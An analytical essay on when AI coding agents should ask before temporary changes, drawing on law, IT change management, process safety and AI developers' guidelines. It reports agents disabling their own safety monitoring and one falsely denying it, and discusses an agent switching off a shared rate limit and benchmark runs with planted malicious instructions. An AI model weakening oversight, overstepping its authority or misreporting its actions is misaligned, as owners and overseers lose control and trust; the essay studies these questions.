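Edwards, in *Harm Principles*, accepts that a stranger who naps in your empty house without leaving a trace wrongs you, and still defends a version of the harm principle. The two positions are compatible because the principle limits what the state may punish, and an act can be wrong without being a crime. Edwards asks whether banning a type of act would prevent harm, even if some acts of that type do none. If the law banned only harmful trespass, more people would enter houses they believed were empty, and some would find the owner at home. Other owners would spend more on locks or feel less at ease. So a ban on all trespass probably prevents harm, even though it also covers the harmless nap.

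Edwards makes a similar argument about speed limits. An expert driver who speeds on a deserted road may endanger nobody, but novices often think they are experts, so a rule that banned only dangerous driving wouldn't slow them down. A rule for agents that exempted harmless temporary changes would likewise depend on the agent's judgement of which changes are harmless, and that judgement, like Waghmare and Sufi's labels, may turn out to be wrong.

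People who tie wrongs to harm can also reply that the nap was risky, because you might have come home early and found a stranger in your bedroom. Edwards argues that even a tiny risk is unjustified if there is little reason to take it and the possible harm is great.

Ripstein and another legal philosopher, Antony Duff, object that such replies give the wrong reason for condemning the nap. The replies depend on what other trespassers might do, or on what might have happened, whereas your complaint is that somebody used your bed. This matters for AI agents because one that asked permission only when it foresaw a risk would ask less and less as its predictions improved, even about the property of people who wanted to be asked.

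Ripstein's view also has critics. *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem* makes the general objection that protecting people as strongly against trivial infringements as against serious ones would forbid far too much, including trivial pollution. Ripstein can partly answer this, because he separates using someone's property from affecting it as a side effect of using your own. Smoke from a neighbour's chimney is a side effect, and wrongs you only if it is excessive. But trivial uses, such as leaning on a stranger's wall to tie a shoelace, remain a problem for him.

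Gardner, in *Ripstein on Private Authority*, argues that an owner's authority over their property needs a justification. He suggests that a system of private property may be justified because, as a whole, it leads people to use things better than other systems would. Others must then respect some foolish decisions by owners, but the system also needs limits. If he is right, owners have a claim to be asked before an agent changes their property, but that claim is weaker if asking about every small change makes everyone's property less useful.

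### The two views applied to the agent's changes

The rate limit is the clearest case. On Ripstein's view, the agent wronged the server team as soon as it switched the limit off for a purpose the team had not chosen, even if no extra request reached the server in those four minutes or the agent thought the settings file belonged to the developer. Someone who considers only risk would probably also object, because the limit protects a shared server and the agent could have tested its own copy.

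Ripstein's theory and a theory based on harm differ on the colleague whose import script read the wrong limit and cancelled a job. Ripstein holds that if you damage something another person depends on but does not own, you wrong only the owner. The colleague depends on the rate limit but doesn't own it, so on this view the agent has harmed the colleague without wronging them. Under a theory based on harm, the colleague has a complaint, but the server team has none if nothing happens to the server. To protect both, a designer needs the agent to ask the owner and to warn those who rely on the setting.

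The case for asking permission is weakest for the skipped test. A colleague wrote the test, but the agent changed only the copy in the developer's folder. If nobody else builds from that folder, the risk is close to zero and the agent has used nothing that belongs to the colleague. Whether the agent needed the developer's permission to skip the test, or to make the stash, depends on what the developer delegated along with the task.

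### Borrowing in English law

In English law, theft requires an intention to deprive the owner permanently. Under section 6(1) of the Theft Act 1968, which the Court of Appeal quotes in *Vinall & Anor v R*, borrowing can meet that requirement only if its length and circumstances make it "equivalent to an outright taking".

The leading case is *R v Lloyd, Bhuee & Ali* (1985). A cinema projectionist lent films to accomplices, who copied them for sale as pirate videos and returned them within hours. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions for conspiracy to steal because the films had lost no value. In his judgment, Lord Lane read section 6(1) narrowly and thought its first part was aimed at people who take things and offer to sell them back to the owner.

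In *Lloyd*, the judges accepted that the copying seriously damaged the film owners' commercial interests, but the prosecution failed because the films were returned. The case therefore shows that theft law is a poor guide to whether a temporary taking does harm. Other laws protected the owners. According to Hansard (1985), a minister told the House of Lords that no further action was necessary because a 1983 Act had already raised the penalties for pirating films.

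Parliament has created separate offences for some temporary takings. Section 12 of the Theft Act covers taking a vehicle without the owner's consent, whether or not the taker means to return it. In *Regina v. Bogacki and Others* (1973), the Court of Appeal held that taking control of a vehicle isn't enough unless it moves at least slightly. Section 11 covers removing exhibits from places open to the public. This section followed the case of Kempton Bunton, who returned a Goya portrait taken from the National Gallery in 1961. A jury acquitted him of stealing the painting but convicted him of stealing the frame, which was never returned.

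Both sections excuse people who believe the owner would have consented if the owner had known of the taking and its circumstances. An agent's designer might want a similar excuse for the stash. But the excuse only protects a person from punishment for an honest mistake, and it doesn't count as the owner's consent.

English courts treat money differently, because someone who borrows banknotes and spends them can give back only other notes. ICLR (1972) reports an appeal by an employee who borrowed from the till against his employer's orders, meaning to repay the money. The employer owed him more in wages than he had taken. The court left juries to decide whether such borrowing is dishonest. In the terms used for agents, repaying the till is compensation rather than restoration.

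The Computer Misuse Act 1990 is closer to the rate limit case. Section 3 makes it a crime to do something to a computer that you know is unauthorised, if you intend to impair its operation or are reckless about doing so. The section expressly includes temporary impairment. An AI agent can't be a defendant, but a person who used one to impair a server for four minutes could not use the server's quick recovery as a defence.

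### Land and computers in the United States

American courts protect land much more strictly than movable things. In a 1997 Wisconsin case in Open Casebook's *Ownership*, a company called Steenberg Homes had to deliver a mobile home. The easiest route crossed a field owned by Harvey and Lois Jacque, who refused permission. The company cleared a path through the snow and delivered the home anyway. It admitted trespass but argued that the Jacques had proved no loss. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld an award of $1 for the trespass and $100,000 in punitive damages.

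The California Supreme Court reached the opposite conclusion about computers in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Samson's *Intel Corp. v. Kourosh Kenneth Hamidi* reports that Hamidi sent six e-mails criticising Intel's employment practices to about 35,000 of its employees, although Intel had objected. The court ruled four to three that this was not a trespass, because the messages neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired their functioning. One dissent argued that Intel had an interest in the integrity of its system, and cited an earlier case in which unauthorised calls to a phone company's system counted as trespass although they did no damage.

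California's courts have since applied the rule to hacking. In a case summarised by the law firm Severson, the plaintiffs alleged that the defendants had copied files containing private legal and medical information. Their trespass claim failed because the files were uncorrupted and the plaintiffs could still use them.

Under this rule, the server team could probably sue over the rate limit if the server slowed down, but not if nothing happened. Even then, they didn't have to put up with the change. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American law that the California court relied on, explains that owners can't sue over harmless meddling with movable property because they may already use reasonable force to prevent it. Intel was free to block Hamidi's messages, and the server team is free to lock its settings file. The law leaves the decision with the owner even when it offers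 no compensation for ignoring the owner's wishes.

### The argument from delegation

The best argument against asking is that someone who delegates a task also delegates the ordinary means of doing it, whether or not those means leave a trace. If you hire a plumber to mend a pipe, the plumber can turn off your water for an hour without asking, because you already decided to allow this when you gave them the job. Ripstein could agree, since the owner still decides how the property is used.

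The Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), another summary of American law, covers people who act on behalf of somebody else, called the principal. Under section 2.02, a representative may do what the principal has expressly or implicitly asked for, along with acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". The representative's understanding of those objectives must be reasonable, given what the principal has said and the circumstances.

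These rules don't bind AI agents directly. A comment on section 1.04 of the Restatement treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them. In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt (2025) uses agency law to analyse the problems AI agents raise, including how much discretion they should have. But he doubts that the usual remedies, such as monitoring and incentives, will work on systems that act very fast and make decisions people can't interpret. Designers can still use section 2.02 as a test of what the person who gave the task would reasonably expect.

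Custom mostly settles what a plumber may do without asking. Customs around coding agents have had little time to develop, and Salerno and colleagues found that developers disagree about what the agents should do. The agent didn't need to stash the developer's edits to explain the failing test, since a separate worktree would have worked as well, though the stash may have been incidental to the task. A developer who asked only for an explanation might be surprised to find the morning's edits missing, even briefly.

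### Changes outside the ordinary means

Three signs suggest that a change goes beyond what the user has delegated. The first is that it affects something that belongs to somebody else, as when a plumber shuts off the water to the whole building. The second is that it interrupts something the user has said they need, such as the kitchen tap. The third is that the job doesn't require it, as when the plumber disconnects the smoke alarm to work more comfortably, even if they mean to reconnect it.

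The first mark is that the change affects a third party's property. Nobody can delegate a right they don't have, so the developer's request can't authorise a change to the server team's settings. The second is that the change overrides an express wish. Implied authority comes from what the principal appears to want, so it can't cover something they have said they don't want. The third is that the change removes a protection. People who give someone a task normally expect existing safeguards to stay in place, and the people a safeguard protects may not notice it's gone.

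| Change | Third party's property | Express wish | Protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stashing edits in the developer's own folder | No | None, unless the developer or project forbids it | Not removed |
| Switching off the rate limit on a shared server | Yes | None known | Removed |
| Skipping a test in the developer's own folder | No | None known | Removed only if somebody relies on the results |

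An agent should ask permission if a change has even one of these marks, and the rate limit has two. The stash has none in the example, but it would have one in OpenClaw's project, whose written rules forbid stashing. The marks don't cover every case. If an agent reinstalled the developer's operating system to investigate a failing test, that change might have none of the three marks and still go far beyond the job.

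An agent may also have to report a change that its implied authority let it make without asking. Under section 8.11 of the same Restatement, a representative must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the principal would want or that matter to the task, unless the principal has said otherwise or a stronger duty to someone else prevents it. The developer might not care about a ten-second skip, but would probably want to know that the agent had moved a morning's work.

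### Why later approval is not consent

If the agent reports everything and the developer replies, "Fine", that approval is ratification in agency law. Under section 4.01 of the Restatement, when a principal affirms an earlier act, it has the same effect as if the representative had been authorized from the start.

Approval after a change can have the same legal effect as permission beforehand, but it is a different choice. The developer can no longer prevent the change, only decide how to respond, and they already know that it went well. Many people would approve of a risk that turned out well even though they would have refused to take it. An agent that counted on later approval would be risking the developer's work, and it would have nothing to rely on if the change went badly.

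Under section 4.06, ratification also doesn't bind principals who were unaware of important facts. A developer who says "thanks" for the explanation without knowing about the stash has not ratified it.

The developer can't ratify on the server team's behalf either. Under section 4.03, only the person for whom a representative acted or claimed to act can ratify the act, and the agent was acting for the developer when it switched off the rate limit. The team can still decide to overlook the change.

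### Emergencies

An emergency can give a representative authority that the task itself didn't give them. Under section 47 of the older Restatement (Second) of Agency, a representative who faces an unforeseen situation and can't reach the principal may do what they reasonably believe is necessary to prevent substantial loss to the interests in their care.

The law also allows people to use a stranger's property in an emergency, but they may have to pay for any damage. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a violent storm, and the waves drove the ship against the dock. The Minnesota Supreme Court found that the crew had acted reasonably but made the shipowner pay for the damage.

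If the agent discovers at night that a runaway script is about to crash the shared server, and nobody on the server team answers, lowering the rate limit for a few minutes could be justified even though the limit isn't the developer's to change. The agent should do no more than the danger requires and tell the team as soon as it can. IT departments have their own procedures for such emergency changes. But if the team foresaw this situation and told agents to leave the limit alone, the agent would have no authority under section 47 to change it.

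A failing test is not an emergency of this kind, even when the developer is at lunch, since nothing is lost if the explanation comes an hour later.

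## How IT and industrial safety handle temporary changes

Engineers had to decide who may make temporary changes long before AI agents existed, and IT departments and chemical plants both have written procedures for this. Approvers in both fields expect a plan for undoing the change, but the plan doesn't replace their approval.

### Change management in IT

Most large IT departments handle changes to working systems through a procedure called change management:

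1. Whoever wants the change writes a request that states what will change, why, when and on which systems.
2. Someone assesses the risk, including the effect on other systems that depend on this one.
3. The requester adds a back-out plan, which lists the steps for returning to the prior state and says when the team should give up and take them.
4. A person or group with authority over the system approves or refuses the request.
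5. After the change, the team checks the result and reviews anything that went wrong.

For a lasting change, the team uses the back-out plan only if something fails. Undoing a temporary change is part of the plan from the start, so the request also has to cover what happens if the old state isn't restored.

ITIL, a set of guidance that many IT departments follow, has three types of change, each with its own route to approval:

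- **Standard changes** are familiar, low in risk and fully documented. Someone with authority approves the type once, and staff then make each change without asking again. This is a form of standing permission.
- **Normal changes** need individual assessment and approval. A manager may approve a small one, while a large one may go to a change advisory board, a group of technical and business staff who consider requests together.
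- **Emergency changes** can't wait for the usual process, such as a repair during an outage. A manager or small group, chosen in advance, decides quickly, and staff may finish the paperwork afterwards.

A good back-out plan can help a change qualify for a simpler approval process. If staff have reversed a type of change many times without trouble, that is a good reason to make it a standard change, but someone with authority has to decide that first. An approver can still refuse a normal change with an excellent back-out plan, for example because it would interrupt customers on a busy day.

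### NIST control CM-3

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security and privacy controls called SP 800-53. FedRAMP's *Configuration Management (CM)* reproduces the part on changes (FedRAMP is the US programme that assesses cloud services for government use). Under control CM-3, an organisation must:

- (a) decide which types of change the control covers, and write this down;
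- (b) review each proposed change of those types and approve or reject it, "with explicit consideration for security and privacy impact analyses";
- (c) document its decisions;
- (d) carry out the approved changes;
- (e) keep records of the changes for a period it chooses;
- (f) monitor and review this work;
- (g) oversee it through a designated body, such as a board, that meets at set times or in set circumstances.

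NIST's discussion of the control, quoted in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3*, includes configuration settings and unscheduled changes. Switching off a server's rate limit could therefore fall under CM-3, and none of its seven parts exempts a change that somebody intends to reverse. Part (a) lets an organisation leave out trivial changes, but the organisation makes that choice, not the person who wants the change.

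In a separate control, NIST tells organisations to keep earlier versions of a system's approved configuration "to support rollback". An organisation that follows both controls has to keep the old version and also get approval for the change.

A stricter addition to CM-3 requires software to block each change until it has the required approvals, and to notify chosen people when an approved change is complete. FedRAMP requires CM-3 for two of the three classes of service it lists, and this addition for only one. But providers in all three classes must analyse how a change could affect security and privacy before making it.

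### Flixborough and the US process-safety rule

On 1 June 1974, an explosion destroyed a chemical plant at Flixborough in England and killed 28 people. The plant processed cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, in a row of six reactors. In late March, staff had found a crack in the fifth reactor. They removed the reactor for repair and connected the fourth to the sixth with a temporary bypass pipe so that production could continue.

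The two openings were at different heights, so the bypass pipe had bends, with flexible bellows at each end. Nobody calculated how the pressure inside would push on a bent pipe, and the only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. The post of works engineer was vacant at the time. The bypass lasted about two months. The official inquiry concluded that it then burst and released the vapour that exploded. The staff had always meant to remove the pipe, but that did not affect whether it could withstand the pressure.

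In the United States, OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992) set rules for plants that handle dangerous chemicals. OSHA is the federal regulator of workplace safety. Paragraph (l) of the rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, requires employers to have written procedures for managing changes. Before any change, according to OSHA, these procedures must address:

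- the technical basis for the change;
- its effect on safety and health;
- any modifications to operating procedures;
- the "necessary time period for the change";
- who has to authorise it.

Employers must also inform and train everyone whose work the change will affect, including maintenance staff and contractors, before the affected part of the plant starts up. Such notice would have helped the night shift on Piper Alpha.

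The rule exempts only a "replacement in kind", such as swapping a worn valve for another that meets the same specification. This kind of replacement makes no relevant difference at any time, whereas a temporary bypass makes a difference until someone removes it. An exemption for agents based on the same principle would cover changes that affect nobody while they are in place, such as skipping a test in a private copy of the code, but not every change that has no lasting effect.

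OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)* says that paragraph (l) covers temporary changes, although the paragraph doesn't use the word "temporary". The guidelines warn that "temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes over the years". They advise employers to set and monitor a time limit, because temporary changes otherwise tend to become permanent. They also advise using paragraph (l)'s procedures to make sure that equipment returns to its original condition. For a minor, well-understood change, it may be enough for an authorised person to review a checklist, provided the people affected are told.

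Washington State's *WAC 296-67-355* goes further than the federal text by requiring procedures for managing change to cover temporary repairs, including temporary pipe repairs.

### Evidence against heavy approval

Approval takes time, and researchers have struggled to find evidence that it reduces failures. The best-known evidence comes from *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019) by DORA, a Google Cloud research team that studies how organisations build and run software. DORA surveyed almost 1,000 people and asked, among other things, whether significant changes needed approval from an outside body, such as a change advisory board or a senior manager.

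Respondents whose organisations had this kind of process were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing of four groups. The groups were based on how often teams released software, how long a finished change took to reach users, how quickly teams recovered from failures, and what share of changes failed. At the median, 46–60% of changes failed in the lowest group, compared with 0–15% in the other three.

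The researchers also tested whether formal approval reduces failures, which is the main argument for it, and found no evidence that it does. Their data instead supported the hypothesis that extra approvals slow teams down, so teams release more changes at once, and these larger releases are riskier.

Putting many changes in one release can make faults harder to find and undo. Suppose each change has a 2% chance of containing a serious fault, independently of the others. A release with one change then has a 2% chance of failing, while a release with 20 changes has about a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰). Releasing the 20 changes separately would produce the same expected number of faults. But when the large release fails, the team has to search all 20 changes for the cause, and backing out the release also removes the changes that worked.

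The 2.6 figure doesn't show that approval makes software less safe. Two of the four measures are about speed, and waiting for a board makes a team slower whether or not it prevents failures. The survey also collected all its answers at one time, so it can't show whether the approvals or the poor results came first. DORA observes that organisations often add approvals after releases go wrong, so the failures may have led to the approvals. The researchers recruited respondents through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts, and they acknowledge that most respondents probably work in organisations familiar with these methods.

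Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* (2014), based on an earlier survey with over 9,200 responses, gave a similar result. Outside approval was associated with much slower delivery, but it had no effect on recovery times and only a "negligible effect on reducing failed changes". The two surveys shared some researchers and methods, so they aren't fully independent evidence.

Records of actual changes avoid some of these problems. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, analysed more than a million changes that firms made in 2019. According to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021), 1.6% of the changes caused an incident. Change advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes the FCA reviewed, and some boards had not rejected any.

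Boards may approve nearly everything because they don't look closely, or because people prepare well when they know a board will read their request. These figures don't show how many rejected changes would have failed. Pinsent Masons reports that major changes caused incidents 3.8% of the time and emergency changes 1.5%. The FCA suggested that staff may be more alert to risk in an emergency. So fast approval needn't mean careless work, although emergency changes may also differ from major ones in size and complexity.

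The same review found that firms with well-established governance had more successful changes, and the FCA recommends strong governance and robust testing. Its findings support questioning what boards do, but not abandoning control over changes. Forrester's *The New Change Management* similarly reports that effective change management was associated with much better availability, but sending every change to a board was not associated with better availability or fewer failures.

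This is fairly good evidence that an outside board adds little protection when it reviews every change, but weaker evidence that boards cause failures. It also has little bearing on asking an owner for consent. DORA criticised approval by people outside the team doing the work, who may not understand the change, but the server team understands its own rate limit better than the agent or the developer does.

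### Peer review, automated checks and small releases

DORA accepted that no individual should control a change from start to finish, and proposed that another team member review it during development. The reviewer knows the code and can respond before the change joins a larger release.

Automated checks can catch problems that a reviewer misses. Tests run on every change, and software can block a change that exceeds a limit, such as a cap on computing costs, even if a colleague has approved it. After a release, monitoring alerts the team to faults, and version control lets the team restore the last working version. The best performers in the 2019 survey released software several times a day and usually recovered from failures in under an hour. Low performers released once every one to six months and took between a week and a month to recover.

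A clear process also seems to help. Respondents who understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be among the best performers. This is also a survey correlation, and it doesn't show that a clear process improves performance, since well-run organisations probably explain many things clearly.

Boards still have a use in this approach. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* has them notify teams, coordinate the teams' work and handle larger business decisions. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* reports that the regulator suggested boards may already work more like "flight control" than like a check on quality. A temporary change may need this kind of coordination even when nobody doubts that it will work, because it could conflict with another change made at the same time.

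Later research mostly supports lighter approval combined with better automation. Puppet's *2020 State of DevOps Report* found that the firms with the most effective change management relied on automated testing and required much less manual approval. DORA's current advice still rests on its 2019 results, but AI has since increased the number of changes people have to review. Google Cloud (2025) reported that teams using more AI tended to have less stable software, and argued that more changes cause instability unless teams have strong tests, version control and fast feedback.

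Spotify's monthly code changes more than doubled with AI assistance, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). The company responded by working on testing, monitoring and its ability to roll back changes. In *AI is an Amplifier*, a talk on DORA's research, Harvey (2026) treats code review itself as a bottleneck that engineering leaders need to move beyond. Peer review was the light alternative in 2019, but there may now be too many changes for peer review as well.

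### Disabling an alert for 15 minutes

Suppose a monitoring program phones the on-call engineer whenever an online shop's database stops responding for two minutes. A colleague plans to restart the database at 02:00 for maintenance, which will take about five minutes. The colleague wants to switch the alert off until 02:15 to avoid waking the engineer unnecessarily.

This seemingly trivial change turns off a safeguard, and OSHA lists changes to alarms among those a chemical plant should review. If the database really fails at 02:06, the engineer won't hear about it until 02:15 at the earliest. If it fails and recovers before then, the engineer may never hear about it. Switching the alert back on restores the setting but doesn't make the call that was missed while it was off.

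The same 15 minutes could go through any of ITIL's three routes, depending on the circumstances:

| | Standard change | Normal change | Emergency change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Situation | A routine restart that the team has done many times | A first attempt at an upgrade, on a database that the payments team also uses | A repair at 03:00, with the alert calling the engineer after every failed restart |
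| Approval | The alert's owner approved this type of change last year | The alert's owner approves this request after consulting the payments team | The manager on call approves by phone |
| Notice | An automatic message to the engineer on call | A message to the engineer and the payments team the day before | An immediate message to both |
| Record | A short entry before the change | A full request with a risk assessment and back-out plan | A brief note at the time and a full entry the next day |

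In the standard route, the owner sets conditions in advance instead of deciding on each change. The owner might let staff switch off only this alert, for at most 15 minutes, during maintenance the staff have announced. If the colleague needs 40 minutes, the change doesn't meet the conditions and becomes a normal one.

The normal request needs more thought because the payments team also relies on the alert. Its risk assessment would include the chance that a real failure goes unnoticed, and the team might ask someone to watch the database in the meantime. The back-out plan would be to switch the alert on early if the upgrade went badly, then send a test call to check that the alert worked. The payments team could still object that customers make many payments at that hour, and the alert's owner could refuse the request or move it to another night.

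In the emergency, the manager has only a minute or two to decide, but still decides before the alert is turned off. The next day's review would cover whether the team missed anything while the alert was off and whether the alert came back on. If the same emergency keeps happening, the team should probably fix the database or write a standard change for it.

### Which features carry over to agents

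Four features of these procedures suit agents well. One is a named owner. Before an agent switches off an alert or a rate limit, it needs to know who can approve the change, and a settings file often doesn't include that information. NIST's catalogue has an optional control for recording who is responsible for each part of a system. An agent could look up the owner in such a record.

An expiry time matters even more for an agent than for a person. The colleague who switched off the alert will probably still be at work at 02:15, but the agent's session may have ended or crashed by then. The limit should also match the length of the task, so an agent that needs a setting for four minutes has no reason to ask for a day.

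The practice of notifying people before a change and after it is undone also applies to AI agents. OSHA recommends that procedures for nonroutine work include steps for telling people when the job is done and the equipment can return to normal. An agent can send both messages with almost no effort, but somebody has to tell it who relies on the setting.

The record should include the old value, the owner's approval, and when the change began and ended. Reviewers in an IT department can also ask the engineer who made the change what happened, but an agent may keep no memory of the session. The record therefore has to contain everything a reviewer will need, and keeping it in an event log is safer than relying on the agent's own account.

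Review meetings don't suit AI agents, because an agent may finish its whole task before a meeting can be arranged, and a board that meets every two weeks can't usefully consider a four-minute change. Agents also make far more changes than people do, so asking a person about each one would recreate the burden that led developers to approve requests without reading them.

These procedures also depend on staff that people running AI agents may not have. The emergency route works because an organisation pays someone to answer the phone at 03:00. A developer who runs an agent alone may have nobody in that role, and the server team may not know that the agent exists. The approver also has to understand the change. A signature on the Flixborough bypass would have been worth little from someone who couldn't calculate the forces on the pipe. For frequent changes, owners can apply their knowledge once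 by writing a standard change with conditions that software can check. A change outside those conditions still needs approval from a person who understands the system and has time to review the request.

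## Choosing to ask first, announce, report afterwards or stay silent

IT departments and chemical plants write their own procedures for temporary changes. Many people who use coding agents have no such procedure, so an agent's behaviour depends partly on general rules its developer wrote for all users. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have published such rules, which cover irreversible actions and human control better than they cover changes an agent plans to undo.

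### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI trains its models to follow the spec but admits that they "do not yet fully reflect" it.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives each rule a level of authority. No developer or user can override a "root" rule, but a user can override a "user-level" rule by explicitly saying so, and context alone can override a "guideline". For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly accepted some swearing. If telling people about side effects were only a guideline, an agent might skip this because the developer seemed to be in a hurry.

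The 2025 edition told models to take extra care with tool calls that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. It also told them to stay within the scope agreed with the user, prefer reversible methods and communicate side effects. The preference for reversible methods helps an agent choose how to do something. For example, it favours `git stash`, which keeps a copy of the developer's edits, over `git restore`, which doesn't. But it doesn't settle whether the agent may move the edits at all.

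OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and open, supporting people's own agency, and acting carefully. The update also revises the guidance on side effects, according to OpenAI's release note, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

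The main change to that guidance is that users can now explicitly switch it off. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and found that "Control and communicate side effects" had moved from root to user level, which allows this. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but includes an assessment from Anthropic's model Opus that it makes no practical difference because users could already do much the same.

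That seems right for the stash. A developer who tells the agent not to mention stashes gives up protection only for their own work. But the developer can't waive the server team's interest in knowing that its rate limit is off. If the developer asked the agent not to tell the team, the agent would need some other reason to do so, perhaps the Spec's value of minimizing harm.

A new root rule requires models to treat side effects as real unless someone explicitly instructs otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test. So an agent can't switch off the rate limit just because it suspects the server is part of an exercise. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule covers only side effects, since direct effects are just as real. Even so, the rule covers all three changes in the running example.

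OpenAI also tells models not to get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. If a project forbids stashing, an agent shouldn't have a second agent do it.

OpenAI also wants models to consider how a user might feel after reflection, for instance about sending an angry email. But it doesn't want a model to treat its prediction of the user's choice as "a decision the user has already made". Similarly, an agent may be 99% sure that the developer would approve of the stash, and may be right, but the developer still hasn't decided.

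However, OpenAI expects agents to fill in details that their instructions leave out and to control real-world side effects carefully. A developer who asks why a test fails hasn't specified how the agent should find out. The agent has to judge whether moving the edits is a detail it may fill in or a decision for the developer. None of these passages settles which it is, because none distinguishes a change the agent will undo from one it will leave in place.

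An agent can badly misjudge what its instructions allow. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two agents had read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied it. The reports do not call either change temporary.

### Anthropic's constitution and Microsoft's draft

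Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. The January 2026 version mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases.

Anthropic acknowledges that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time when Claude is doing a long task alone. It suggests that Claude look for ways to keep working, such as asking a question without stopping or making its choices clear and reversible. It also asks Claude to be especially careful about potentially destructive actions, because a pause is usually most worth the delay just before one.

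This advice treats reversibility as a reason to carry on, which works for the skipped test but less well for the rate limit. Switching the limit off destroys nothing and is easy to reverse, so an agent that looked only for destructive actions might not pause, even though the server would be unprotected while the limit was off.

The constitution's priority on safety applies more clearly to some temporary changes. Claude should generally put safety first when its aims conflict, and safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight. An agent that paused an event log for a minute would undermine oversight for that minute, and switching the log back on would not recover the missing entries.

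Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. If the server team has forbidden changes to the rate limit, an agent that can't find the fault without changing it should say so. If nobody has made a rule about the limit, this principle doesn't help the agent decide what to do. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, but it intends a revised version to guide development from 2027.

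### How often an agent would have to ask

A cautious designer might have the agent ask whenever these rules leave doubt. To estimate how many questions that could involve, Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, and counted how often different policies would have stopped the agent to ask for approval. No one was trying to attack the agent in 1,209 of the runs, while the rest contained malicious instructions that the benchmark had planted for the agent to find.

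They compared three main policies. Under a simple read/write rule, the agent asks before every write. Under a high-severity rule, it asks only before the most serious actions. Under their own policy, it asks before any action it couldn't undo exactly. Once it has read data, it also asks before sending anything out, unless the owner has approved the destination.

| Policy | Approval points in 1,209 harmless runs | Average per run | Attack actions stopped, out of 29 |
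| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-severity rule | 1,087 | 0.90 | 9 |
| Read/write rule | 1,895 | 1.57 | 18 |
| Waghmare and Sufi's policy | 1,904 | 1.57 | 29 |

The researchers' policy produced nine more prompts than the read/write rule, though they had hoped for fewer. It would have stopped the agent at about 22% of the 8,761 tool calls in the harmless runs. Only 119 of the 770 harmless runs that originally succeeded would have finished without a prompt, compared with 312 under the high-severity rule.

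The policy's better record against attacks covers only the 29 actions that the researchers could link to a successful attack, and all 11 of the extra actions it stopped depend on treating web pages as a possible route for leaking data.

Paying attention to reversibility saved few prompts, probably in part because few tools qualify for the exemption. Of the 203 tools in their registry that change something, the researchers rated only 31 as exactly restorable and 115 as irreversible. Many of these ratings are doubtful, and they don't account for how often agents use each tool.

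Saving the prior state didn't help much either. In a variant of the policy, if the agent had first saved a copy of a private file, it could add text to the file without asking. This removed one approval point from the harmless runs, leaving 1,903. These benchmarks don't test programming, and a coding agent might benefit more because it edits files constantly.

Nobody saw or answered the prompts in the replay, and the count continues past points where a real refusal might have ended the run. The count therefore measures how often a policy would interrupt people, but not how many mistakes they would catch.

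### What a 93% approval rate can show

A careful person would approve most of an agent's requests if most were reasonable, so the 93% approval rate that Salerno and colleagues cite for Claude Code doesn't prove that nobody reads the prompts.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 are for changes that would cause trouble. If the user approves 93% of the requests, they refuse 70. Those 70 could include all 20 bad changes or none of them. If the user chose the 70 at random, they would stop about one or two bad changes. The approval rate is the same in all these cases, so it can't show whether the prompts help the user stop bad changes.

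A company deciding whether its agent should ask first needs to know what share of bad changes asking would prevent. It could estimate this by having testers work with an agent that sometimes proposes a change they should refuse, then counting how often they refuse it.

For some temporary changes, even careful users will probably catch few of the bad requests, because a bad request may look exactly like a good one when the agent makes it. A developer who is asked "May I set your edits aside for a minute?" can't tell that the session will crash before the agent restores them. Asking is more useful when the person knows something the agent doesn't, for example that a colleague is about to run an import.

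### A rule for deciding when to ask

These considerations fit into a simple comparison. Let

- *p* be the chance that the temporary change causes trouble
- *L* be the average loss if it does
- *e* be the share of bad changes that a question would stop
- *c* be the cost of interrupting somebody with the question.

If the agent goes ahead without asking, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it asks, it always incurs the cost *c*, and the expected loss from the bad changes that still get through is (1 − *e*) × *p* × *L*. Asking is therefore cheaper when

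*e* × *p* × *L* > *c*

The numbers below are illustrative. Suppose an interruption costs $2, or two minutes of somebody's time at $60 an hour, and that asking first would prevent half of all bad changes.

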